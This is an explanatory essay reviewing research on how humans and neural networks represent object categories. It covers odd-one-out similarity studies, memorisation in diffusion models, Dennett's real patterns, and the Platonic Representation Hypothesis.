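The standard collection, called THINGS, has 1,854 everyday objects. That makes about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to ask about. Researchers have collected about 4.7 million answers from some 12,000 people online, which is 0.44% of the total, and they fit a simple model to predict the rest. The method comes from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019). It gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The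 probability that object k is the odd one out is then

e^(x_i · x_j) / (e^(x_i · x_j) + e^(x_i · x_k) + e^(x_j · x_k))

where x_i, x_j and x_k are the three objects' lists.

With two dimensions, "food" and "yellow", a banana might be (2, 1), a strawberry (2, 0) and a yellow taxi (0, 1). The similarity is 4 for the banana and the strawberry, 1 for the banana and the taxi, and 0 for the strawberry and the taxi. The taxi is therefore the odd one out with probability e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0), or about 94%.

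The dimensions come from training, which starts with random numbers in, for example, 100 dimensions and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable. As with a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most of the numbers near zero, and researchers name the dimensions afterwards from the objects that score highest. Because the numbers can't be negative, one property can't cancel another, and researchers can read an object's number on a dimension as how much of that property it has. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions produced from people's answers, including "animal-related", "food-related", "red", "tubular" and "long or thin".

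### Asking language models the same questions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models the same 4.7 million questions. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers then fitted dimensions to each model's answers. They kept 66 to match the number found for people, so the match isn't a finding, though further dimensions added little to the predictions.

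| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from their own dimensions | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Best possible prediction, given inconsistent answers | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Objects placed in the right category | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | – | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |
| Dimensions needed per object | 7–13 | 2–10 | 3–8 |

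Guessing would predict 33.3% of the choices. For the third row, Du and colleagues used a prototype method. They averaged the objects in each of 18 categories and assigned each remaining object to the nearest average. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on this task. The questions for Gemini contained only photographs and no category names, so its answers must depend on properties that separate animals from vehicles and tools from food. The result is weaker evidence about ChatGPT-3.5, because the definitions in its questions could name an object's category, for example by calling a hammer a hand tool. Dimensions fitted to random representations weren't interpretable, so the fitting method doesn't produce interpretable dimensions by itself.

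The models differed from people mainly on visible properties. People had dimensions for white, red and black, and neither model did. This is unsurprising for ChatGPT-3.5, which had only read definitions, and definitions seldom mention colour. Gemini had the photographs but still lacked dimensions for specific colours, although it had dimensions for roundness and for dense groups of small things. The models also divided some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables and livestock. Xu, Peng and colleagues found a similar result when they compared people and language models on about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). From text alone, the models learned the parts of human concepts that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not the parts that do.

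Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of scenes. The models hadn't been asked about these photographs, so the researchers used CLIP's activations to estimate where each one would fall on the dimensions. They calculated how similar each pair of photographs was by these estimates and by the activity in each small region of the brain, then correlated the two. The match was best in areas that respond selectively to scenes, bodies or faces. Overall, Gemini's dimensions matched brain activity about 85% as well as the dimensions from people's choices did, and ChatGPT's about 60% as well. CLIP supplied the estimates in every case, so it may account for part of the match, but it can't easily account for all of it, because CLIP's own dimensions matched the selective areas less well than Gemini's did.

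These dimensions describe a model's answers, and its activations may be arranged differently. For the open model Qwen2-VL, similarities between 48 objects calculated from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those calculated from activations in its visual part correlated at only 0.42. A dimension called "animal-related" therefore needn't correspond to a direction in any one layer.

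### The same choice for different reasons

A model can match people's choices while relying on the wrong features. Given a banana, a lemon and a fire engine, someone sorting by food and someone sorting by colour will both pick the fire engine as the odd one out. Given the banana, the strawberry and the taxi, the first will pick the taxi and the second will pick the strawberry. If we lower the "food" numbers in the example from 2 to 0.5, the strawberry becomes the most likely choice, with a probability of 54%.

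Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for such differences in VGG16, the classifier that labelled a banana a toaster. VGG16 can't answer questions, so they took its activations for three pictures, treated the two most similar as the pair, and repeated this for 20 million triplets. Fitting gave 70 dimensions for VGG16 and 68 for people. Two experts, who didn't know whether a dimension came from VGG16 or from people, judged whether it was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", or mainly semantic, such as "food-related". Semantic dimensions dominated in people. VGG16 and four other networks had more that were visual or mixed. CLIP also leaned towards visual properties, but less strongly.

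This finding is compatible with that of Du and colleagues, who found that people rely on visual properties more than models do, because the two comparisons involve different kinds of model. People use colour and shape more than a language model does, and use meaning more than an image classifier does.

The overall correlation between VGG16's similarities and people's was 0.55. Some single dimensions matched much better, up to 0.80, but even dimensions that matched well could differ in meaning. One of VGG16's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, yet some pictures of animals scored very low on it and some pictures of cages and mesh scored high. The usual checks had missed this kind of mismatch. When Mahner and colleagues generated pictures to score highly on VGG16's dimensions, the pictures fitted the names people had given the dimensions.

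They also removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizable share of triplets, people and VGG16 made the same choice because of different dimensions. A high similarity score therefore can't establish that a model relies on the same properties as people. Agreement over millions of varied triplets is still good evidence that the model groups objects much as people do, since a model that used only colour would disagree with people on too many of them. To test whether the model relies on the same properties, researchers need triplets on which those properties conflict, as shape and texture do in the picture of a cat with elephant skin.

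Agreement on similarity also leaves out much of what people know. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* points out that people have far more information about each concept than the task requires. Someone can group a banana with a strawberry without using the knowledge that bananas turn brown or grow in bunches.

### Training networks towards human judgements

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that training data affect how closely models match people. On triplets where people's answers were very consistent, networks trained on ImageNet made many errors, while models trained on pictures with text made almost none. Models still make errors on harder triplets. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out,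 but most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained networks to give answers closer to people's. The THINGS answers cover too few pictures to train a large network without overfitting, so the researchers froze a strong vision model and trained a linear adapter on its output to predict people's choices. This "teacher" was right 61.7% of the time, and people's own inconsistency limits any model to about 67%. The researchers then used the teacher to label millions of triplets of ImageNet pictures and trained other networks on those labels.

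They tested the networks on new questions of three kinds. The percentages show how often a network gave the answer that most people gave:

| Question | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

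A network can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because the majority's answer is easier to predict than an individual's. The largest gains were for broad categories, where the worst network had been barely better than guessing. Before training, one network's activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards they were close to those for other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or slightly outperformed the better untrained networks, so training on language hadn't removed the difference.

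The adapter is a linear transformation, so it can only reweight and mix what the frozen model already computes. The model must therefore have contained much of the information behind people's choices, but with different weights. Networks retrained to change this weighting improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they learned categories from one labelled picture each, and they also performed better on unusual photographs. This is evidence that human-like grouping is useful to a network, though ordinary training often doesn't produce it.

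### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues compared people's categories with clusters in the activations and word vectors of more than 40 language models. A category saves effort because it lets us treat many things alike, but it also loses the differences between them. Their score adds the two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. With N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

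complexity = log₂ N − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …) / N

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group. The weight β was 1. A lower score is better.

Suppose a model places five words on a line, with "robin" at 0, "sparrow" at 1, "penguin" at 8, "chair" at 10 and "table" at 11. Putting all five in one group gives zero complexity and a distortion of 21.2, while putting each in its own group gives a complexity of 2.3 and zero distortion. People would make two groups, birds and furniture, with a complexity of 0.97 and a distortion of 7.7, so their sum, L, is about 8.7. A clustering program would put the penguin with the furniture, which leaves the complexity the same but lowers the distortion to 1.0 and L to about 2.0.

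In the real data, the models' clusters always had lower scores than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning. The example suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap. People's categories are lists of words without coordinates, so measuring their distortion requires vectors from another source. The models' clusters came from k-means, which searches for groups with low distortion. Clusters made to fit a set of vectors will tend to score lower than categories that people formed without those vectors. The score also had no clear relation to a model's results on a test of general knowledge.

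The other two comparisons are easier to interpret. The researchers measured agreement on categories on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groups. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The old word2vec vectors did about as well as modern models. Broad categories therefore seem easy to learn from which words occur together, as one would expect from Nava and Wyart's work on hierarchies.

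Models and people agreed less on how typical each item is of its category. If a model captured typicality as people do, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is, and the model's ranking of items by closeness would correlate with people's ratings. For the vectors a model assigns to words before further processing, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that grouped items best did even worse on typicality.

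The models may still have information about typicality, because the test measures only the angle between two vectors. A model might represent typicality along some other direction or work it out when asked. Shani and colleagues needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. In people, similarity and typicality do seem to be linked. In the 2019 paper that introduced the fitting method, dimensions derived only from odd-one-out choices could also predict typicality ratings.

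### Correct definitions, faulty use

A language model can also define a category in words, which an image classifier can't. We usually trust a person's definition. Someone who can explain that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can probably recognise one, and someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5 will make the same mistake every time. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept. They call this false appearance of understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages of that name.

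In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. To find out how common such failures are, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the model had to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

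In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fitted the concept. In an automated test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded the answers.

The published rates need care. Where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate, so that 1 means no better than guessing. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, undoes the doubling for the last two tests, and the same correction applies to classification:

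| Test | Published rate | Share wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging their own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Automated test | 0.62 | 31% |

Even after the correction, the models failed far more often at using concepts than at defining them. A single definition may be too easy a test, so the researchers also required several correct classifications before they credited a model with passing. This improved its later answers only modestly.

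They have a weaker answer to the objection that people might fail too. They give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they don't report human scores on the same questions. Some of the questions seem hard. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided which biases the posts showed. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with the experts about a particular post. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the 28% is specific to models.

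The newest models in the study were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and they judged their own examples much more consistently. Their published inconsistency rates were 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. But on the automated test, o3-mini was inconsistent 33% of the time and GPT-4o 23%. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and models have improved greatly since. The study therefore supports the claim that a model can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but it is weaker evidence of how often current models do so.

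## Whether a learned category is a pattern

A person and a model that sort objects the same way for different reasons may have found different patterns in them. To claim this, we need a test for whether a pattern exists. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes one based on data compression. Dennett was mainly interested in whether beliefs are real, but the paper develops the test on a simpler case, six small frames of black and white dots.

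### The striped frames

Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also added random noise, in different amounts for different frames.

One way to send someone a frame is to give the colour of each of its 900 dots in turn. Dennett calls this description the bit map, and it takes 900 bits, one per dot. Another way is to send the rule ("ten black, ten white") and a list of the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Data with no description shorter than the bit map are random.

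Dennett gives no totals for the shorter descriptions, but we can calculate them. Stating the position of one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, so a list of exceptions is short only if there are few of them. A better code uses the fact that wrong dots are less common than right ones. If each dot has probability p of being the wrong colour, the shortest possible code for the errors averages

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

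| Dots with the wrong colour | List of positions | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 10% | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 25% | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 50% | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

The rule adds a few dozen bits to each total. The bars in Dennett's two frames with 25% noise pass the test, but only with the better code, because a plain list of exceptions would be two and a half times as long as the bit map. The noisiest frame looks like pure static, and Dennett accepts that the rule doesn't shorten its description. The bars are therefore no longer a pattern in the dots, even though the same program printed the frame.

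### Unseen patterns and rival patterns

A real pattern can be invisible to some observers. If we rewrote a noisy frame's 900 bits as hexadecimal digits, four bits to a digit, hardly anyone would notice the bars. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we can't. The faint signals that let a network trained on relabelled dogs recognise real cats are an example. They predict the labels of new photographs better than chance, so they would shorten the description of a long enough list of labels.

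Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, which means fewer errors but more work. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares such rules by adding the length of the rule to the number of bits needed to correct its errors. For the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per error, repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the rule and 10 for errors, a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the whole string takes 16. Both rules have lower totals than the copy, though different digits count as errors under each.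 Repeating "01101110" twice has a still lower total of 8, with no errors. Similarly, a network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape can both label photographs well while making different mistakes.

If observers can disagree about what is pattern and what is noise without either being wrong, patterns may seem to exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett attributes this view to the philosopher Richard Rorty, and some of Dennett's own remarks encourage it. He describes a pattern as "by definition" a candidate for recognition, and says that the choice between two equally good patterns is up to the observer. Dennett replies that people have got rich by selling astrology but never by betting on it. Gładziejewski explains more clearly what depends on the observer. An observer's aims and limits decide which of several short descriptions is best to use, but not how accurately each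 one fits the data. On this account, patterns are real, but a set of data need not have a single correct one.

A second worry is that we could shorten any description by inventing a name for it. We could call the noisiest frame "F" and send one letter. Dennett answers that a system of names has to cover every possible frame, and for 900-dot frames that takes 900 bits per name. According to reading notes published by Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues for a stricter test, in which a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. So if a probe needs many weights of its own to read "banana" from a layer, much of the pattern may be in the probe, as it was when Hewitt and Liang's larger probe memorised random tags.

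### The fruit network's labels

The test gives an odd result for the fruit classifier if we apply it carelessly. With 90 possible labels, each label takes about 6.5 bits, so the labels for all 61,934 pictures take about 400,000 bits. The network's seven million weights, at the usual 32 bits each, take about 224 million bits. Describing the labels with the weights therefore takes more than 500 times as many bits as listing them.

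But Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger world of data. The network can label new pictures without any more weights, so it would start to save bits after about 35 million similar pictures. The labels could also be sent in fewer bits if the receiver already had the pictures and the training program. The sender could give the first few thousand labels, let the receiver train a network on them, and then send only corrections to that network's errors. Frames of the same turning fruit look so alike that corrections would probably be rare. The labels therefore do have a short description, but it consists of the first few thousand labels and the corrections, not the finished weights.

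A large enough network can memorise random labels and give every training picture its assigned label. But no description of random labels is shorter than the list of them, so by Dennett's test the network hasn't learned a pattern. Without some limit like this, every network that fits its training set would count as having learned a pattern.

### Copies in an image generator

It's easier to test what a network has stored if the network produces pictures instead of labels. Most of the evidence concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds noise to a picture and adjusts the weights so that the network's output is closer to the original. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and has the network remove it in many small steps.

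A generator that minimised its training loss perfectly would copy a training picture every time, as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) also notes. The output with the lowest loss is an average of the training pictures, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced the noisy picture. Suppose there are two training pictures of one pixel each, with the values 0 and 10, and the noisy value is 6. The best output is 5.2 if the noise has a standard deviation of 10, but 9.9995, almost exactly the second picture, if the standard deviation is 1.

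Real generators do copy training pictures, but rarely. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) searched for copies in Stable Diffusion, an open generator trained on 160 million captioned pictures. They chose the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they compared them with the training pictures. From 175 million generated pictures they recovered 94 training pictures by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 when they also judged by eye. That is about 0.03% of the captions they tried, even though they had picked captions likely to produce copies.

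The model's size also limits how much it can copy. Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights, or about 5.6 per training picture. At 32 bits each, that is 22 bytes per picture, while an uncompressed picture of the size it generates takes 786,432 bytes. The weights can't contain all the pictures in recognisable detail. But 22 bytes is an average, and the weights could still hold a few copies. Storing 109 pictures uncompressed would take about 2.4% of the file.

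Google's Imagen, a larger generator than Stable Diffusion, copied more. Nasr and colleagues recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures from Imagen. They also recovered 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training set, but none in 10,000 attempts of this kind on Stable Diffusion. They suggest that Imagen copies more because it has more capacity and trained for longer on fewer pictures.

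Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though the search favoured such pictures. A stored copy can therefore also capture a regularity. If a picture occurs 100 times, "this picture, 100 times" is a much shorter description than 100 separate ones. By Dennett's test, the repeated picture is a real pattern in the collection, and a generator that stores it has compressed its data, though it hasn't learned anything general about what the picture shows. Repetition doesn't explain the three unique pictures recovered from Imagen.

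In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) found an intermediate case. They repeatedly added noise to a picture and had Stable Diffusion remove it, without giving the model a caption. In one run of 10,000 cycles, the picture turned into a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for more than 2,000 cycles, then turned into a room with a white couch. The room's layout came back each time, even after the noise had destroyed almost everything, while the artwork on the wall kept changing. Online shops use these two rooms as backgrounds for many artworks. The model had therefore stored what a very narrow family of pictures had in common.

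Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls such largely intact copies "template verbatims" and found them in newer generators too, even ones trained on de-duplicated pictures.

### Two generators and one face

A generated picture that matches no training picture could still combine pieces of several. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) used a more direct test in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained two generators on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then started both from the same noise.

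When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the generators produced near-copies of them. With 1,000, the results resembled training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two generators produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the closest photograph in either set. If each generator had been reproducing or recombining its own photographs, the two faces should have differed, so both must have learned something the two sets had in common.

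However, some of the agreement comes from the networks' shared architecture. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that such networks tend to represent pictures using wave-like components that follow the contours and smooth areas, even for artificial pictures where another method would be better. The shared result therefore reflects both regularities in faces and a bias built into the networks. Dennett would expect this, since observers of the same kind tend to pick out the same patterns.

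In the newest work, *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured the change from copying to generalising by calculating how much a generated picture reveals about which training set its model had. This amount is zero if models trained on different sets produce the same range of pictures. They trained models of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures. The amount was high while the models copied, fell gradually over more than a tenfold increase in the number of pictures, and then fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number. Larger models needed more training pictures before they stopped copying. Just after the models stopped copying, their pictures were new but blurred, and more training pictures made them more realistic, so a generator can stop copying before it has learned the regularities well.

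Whether a generator copies its training pictures also depends on how long it is trained. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that a generator first learns to make good pictures and starts copying only if training continues much longer. According to Sharma and Martiniani's summary of the result, the time before copying begins grows about in proportion to the number of training pictures, while the time needed to make good pictures hardly changes. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) reports that a model can fit its training pictures too closely, by the usual measure of loss, and still generate new ones. A gap between training loss and test loss is therefore poor evidence of copying.

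### Whether different models find the same regularity

The two face generators had the same design and the same kind of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that even models of different kinds, including models trained only on pictures and models trained only on text, represent things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. It hypothesizes that they are all converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

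Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations in an image model were closest. They did the same for the captions in a language model, then measured the fraction of neighbours that matched. For example, suppose an image model's three nearest neighbours for a banana are a lemon, a plantain and a yellow taxi, while a language model's are a lemon, a plantain and a strawberry. The overlap is 2/3. With ten neighbours out of 1,023, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01.

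Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a flaw in some of the other evidence. Measures that compare the similarities of all pairs of items give higher scores to wider models, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, found the threshold t that scores rarely exceeded by chance, and rescaled the real score s:

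calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

They then checked how closely the scores correlated with the language model's ability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, an all-pairs measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of neighbours. They conclude that models' representations are increasingly alike in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are.

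Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that image and language models agree in any detail even on nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the two kinds of model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed in agreement as the collection grew. Stronger language models and richer captions didn't bring the agreement between image and language models up to that level.

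Part of this fall comes from the measure. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the small collection but less than a ten-thousandth of 1% of the large one, so matching them in the large one requires much finer agreement. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% at each collection size, the overlap was stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree largely because they apply tests of different strength to the same models. They also conclude that convergence in overall distances "remains open". In one family of language models, calibrating the best match over all layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but when they compared fixed layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend.

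Another proposal is that the structure of relations between items converges at both large and small scales. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports this with minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the shortest possible total length of links. But every tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared between the trees of image and language models, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours.

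A claim that models converge can also be empty. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that with few enough items and a loose enough standard of sameness, convergence is nearly guaranteed. Suppose two representations count as the same whenever a linear map turns one into the other. If there are no more pictures than dimensions, and no picture's vector is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map will turn those vectors into any other set, even a random one. The claim is therefore informative only if it specifies which differences between models to ignore.

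The convergence claim also faces philosophical objections. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues, the "statistical model of reality" that Huh and colleagues describe isn't a representation, so representations can't literally converge on it. Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument also assumes that each kind of data records the underlying events without losing anything. A caption that gives the make of a car but not its pose breaks that assumption. Landau and Keren allow a weaker claim, that models converge on similar statistics of whatever produces their data. But they warn that models might also agree because they track the same accidental correlation, so agreement alone can't show what a model's states represent.

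For categories, the coarse agreement between models is what matters, and it is also the best supported. Koepke and colleagues find that image and text models broadly match in which kinds of things they distinguish, but differ in how they arrange things within a kind. For example, an image model and a language model may both group bananas with other fruit but differ in which two bananas they represent as most alike.

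### The word and the picture in one model

Some models process both text and pictures, so researchers can compare how a single layer represents each. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) did this with a small version of Google's Gemma 3. They took the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a direction. Then they adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until its activations pointed in that direction, and asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the direction from the word must have matched something in how Gemma represents pictures of Jupiter.

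They tested over 100 words at seven layers. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons. But the questions named the type of thing, as in "What animal is in the image?", and with only four seasons a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without these hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. It could not recognise famous people or nationalities at any layer. Some of the pictures contained the written word instead of the thing, like the inputs that CLIP's spider neuron responds to.

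A simpler check used photographs of apples and oranges. In the early and late layers, the direction for "apple" was closer to the apple photographs than to the orange ones, and the direction for "orange" was closer to the orange photographs. In the middle layers, both directions were closer to white noise than to either fruit, and the method of drawing pictures also failed there. Another model, InternVL 3, had no such gap.

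These results are good evidence that one direction can represent both the word for a thing and its appearance, at least for some things. They are weaker evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, because Gemma learned from text and pictures together, so the results don't show two separate models agreeing. "Layer one" is the first layer of the language part, and a separate vision network has already processed the picture by then.

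### The four senses again

The claim that a network has learned **a regularity in the training images** is informative because it could be false. It is false of a network that has memorised random labels, and of a generator that was trained on only 100 faces and copies them. Evidence for the claim has to come from outside the training set. For example, the network might label new pictures accurately, or a second generator trained on different photographs might produce the same face. The claim remains vague until someone names the regularity. Yellow, a curved outline, small contours and signals invisible to people may all predict the label "banana" in the same collection.

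A classifier with one layer has a template of a banana, meaning a single stored picture, but a deep network does not. The closest thing to a template in a generator is a memorised picture, and most of what generators produce doesn't come from one.

The claim about **activations** is trivial if it means only that banana pictures produce some activations, because every picture does so in every network, trained or not. Dennett's second example, the Game of Life, suggests how the claim could be informative. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and a five-cell shape called a glider moves across it. Someone who tracks gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell, at the risk of an occasional error. A direction in activation space can be used for prediction in a similar way. Just before the fruit network's output, the distance along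 one direction gives the banana score exactly. If the distance along a single direction in an earlier layer predicted the score for new pictures, even roughly, it would be a real pattern in that layer's activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether there is one, and the answer may differ between layers.

**The arrangement of weights** is the sense of "pattern" that most easily becomes empty. Any file of weights computes some function, and we could say that whatever the function labels "banana" fits its banana pattern. But that would be just as true of a network with random weights, and it would make the printed sticker a perfect fit for the toaster pattern because the network labels it "toaster". If the claim is instead that a separate part of the file holds the banana, it is false of the fruit network, whose labels share nearly all their weights.

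The claim about weights becomes informative when we compare their length with that of the data they can reproduce. Stable Diffusion has 22 bytes of weights per training picture, so it can generate varied, realistic pictures only by using what pictures have in common. Gładziejewski similarly describes a language model as a heavily compressed version of its training text. But a program that compresses photographs also uses real patterns in them, and few people would say it has the concept of a banana.

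## Whether these representations count as concepts

People use the concept of a banana for much more than compressing pictures. They pick out bananas in a shop, infer that there is edible flesh under the peel, and form new thoughts, such as that of a boat shaped like a banana. They can also misapply the concept, for example by taking a plantain for a banana. Two people must share the concept to argue about whether bananas are berries.

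Theories differ over which of these abilities are essential to having a concept, and not all networks have the same ones. An image classifier outputs only scores for a fixed list of labels, while a language model can answer questions about cats, livers and most other things people write about.

### Sorting cats from other things

Image classifiers sort images well, but philosophers have long found it hard to explain how anyone could learn a general category from particular examples. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle can't be equilateral, isosceles or scalene, but must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the passage, and he and David Hume held that we reason about particular triangles and let them stand for the rest. But Hume couldn't explain how the mind picks suitable examples, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

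In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks show how minds could abstract from experience, as these philosophers thought they did. In its pixels, a cat seen from the front may be more like a dog seen from the front than a cat seen from behind. Repeated filtering and pooling reduce the effect of viewpoint, until different views of cats lie close together in activation space and apart from views of dogs. On this account, the general idea of a cat is a region of that space. Because the region isn't a picture, it needn't show one pose or all of them. Similar steps in reverse could produce particular examples from the region, which would answer Hume's problem.

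Buckner claims only that networks form "subjective category representations" and leaves aside concepts that require objective standards of correctness and agreement between people. According to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), Buckner's later book claims more broadly that suitably built and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental abilities.

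The theory explains how a network can ignore pose, but not which properties it keeps. The classifier that labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant had also learned to ignore pose. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, lists several ways to tell sweaters from shoes. A network could use the shapes that define them; clues that people also use, such as shoelaces; or reliable clues that people ignore, such as fine texture. It could also use coincidences in the training data, as one network did when it told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

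Networks can't have learned only accidents of their training data, because engineers routinely reuse large parts of a trained network for a new task with little new data. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and suspects that more of the useful ones are non-human. A human concept, in this sense, is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about.

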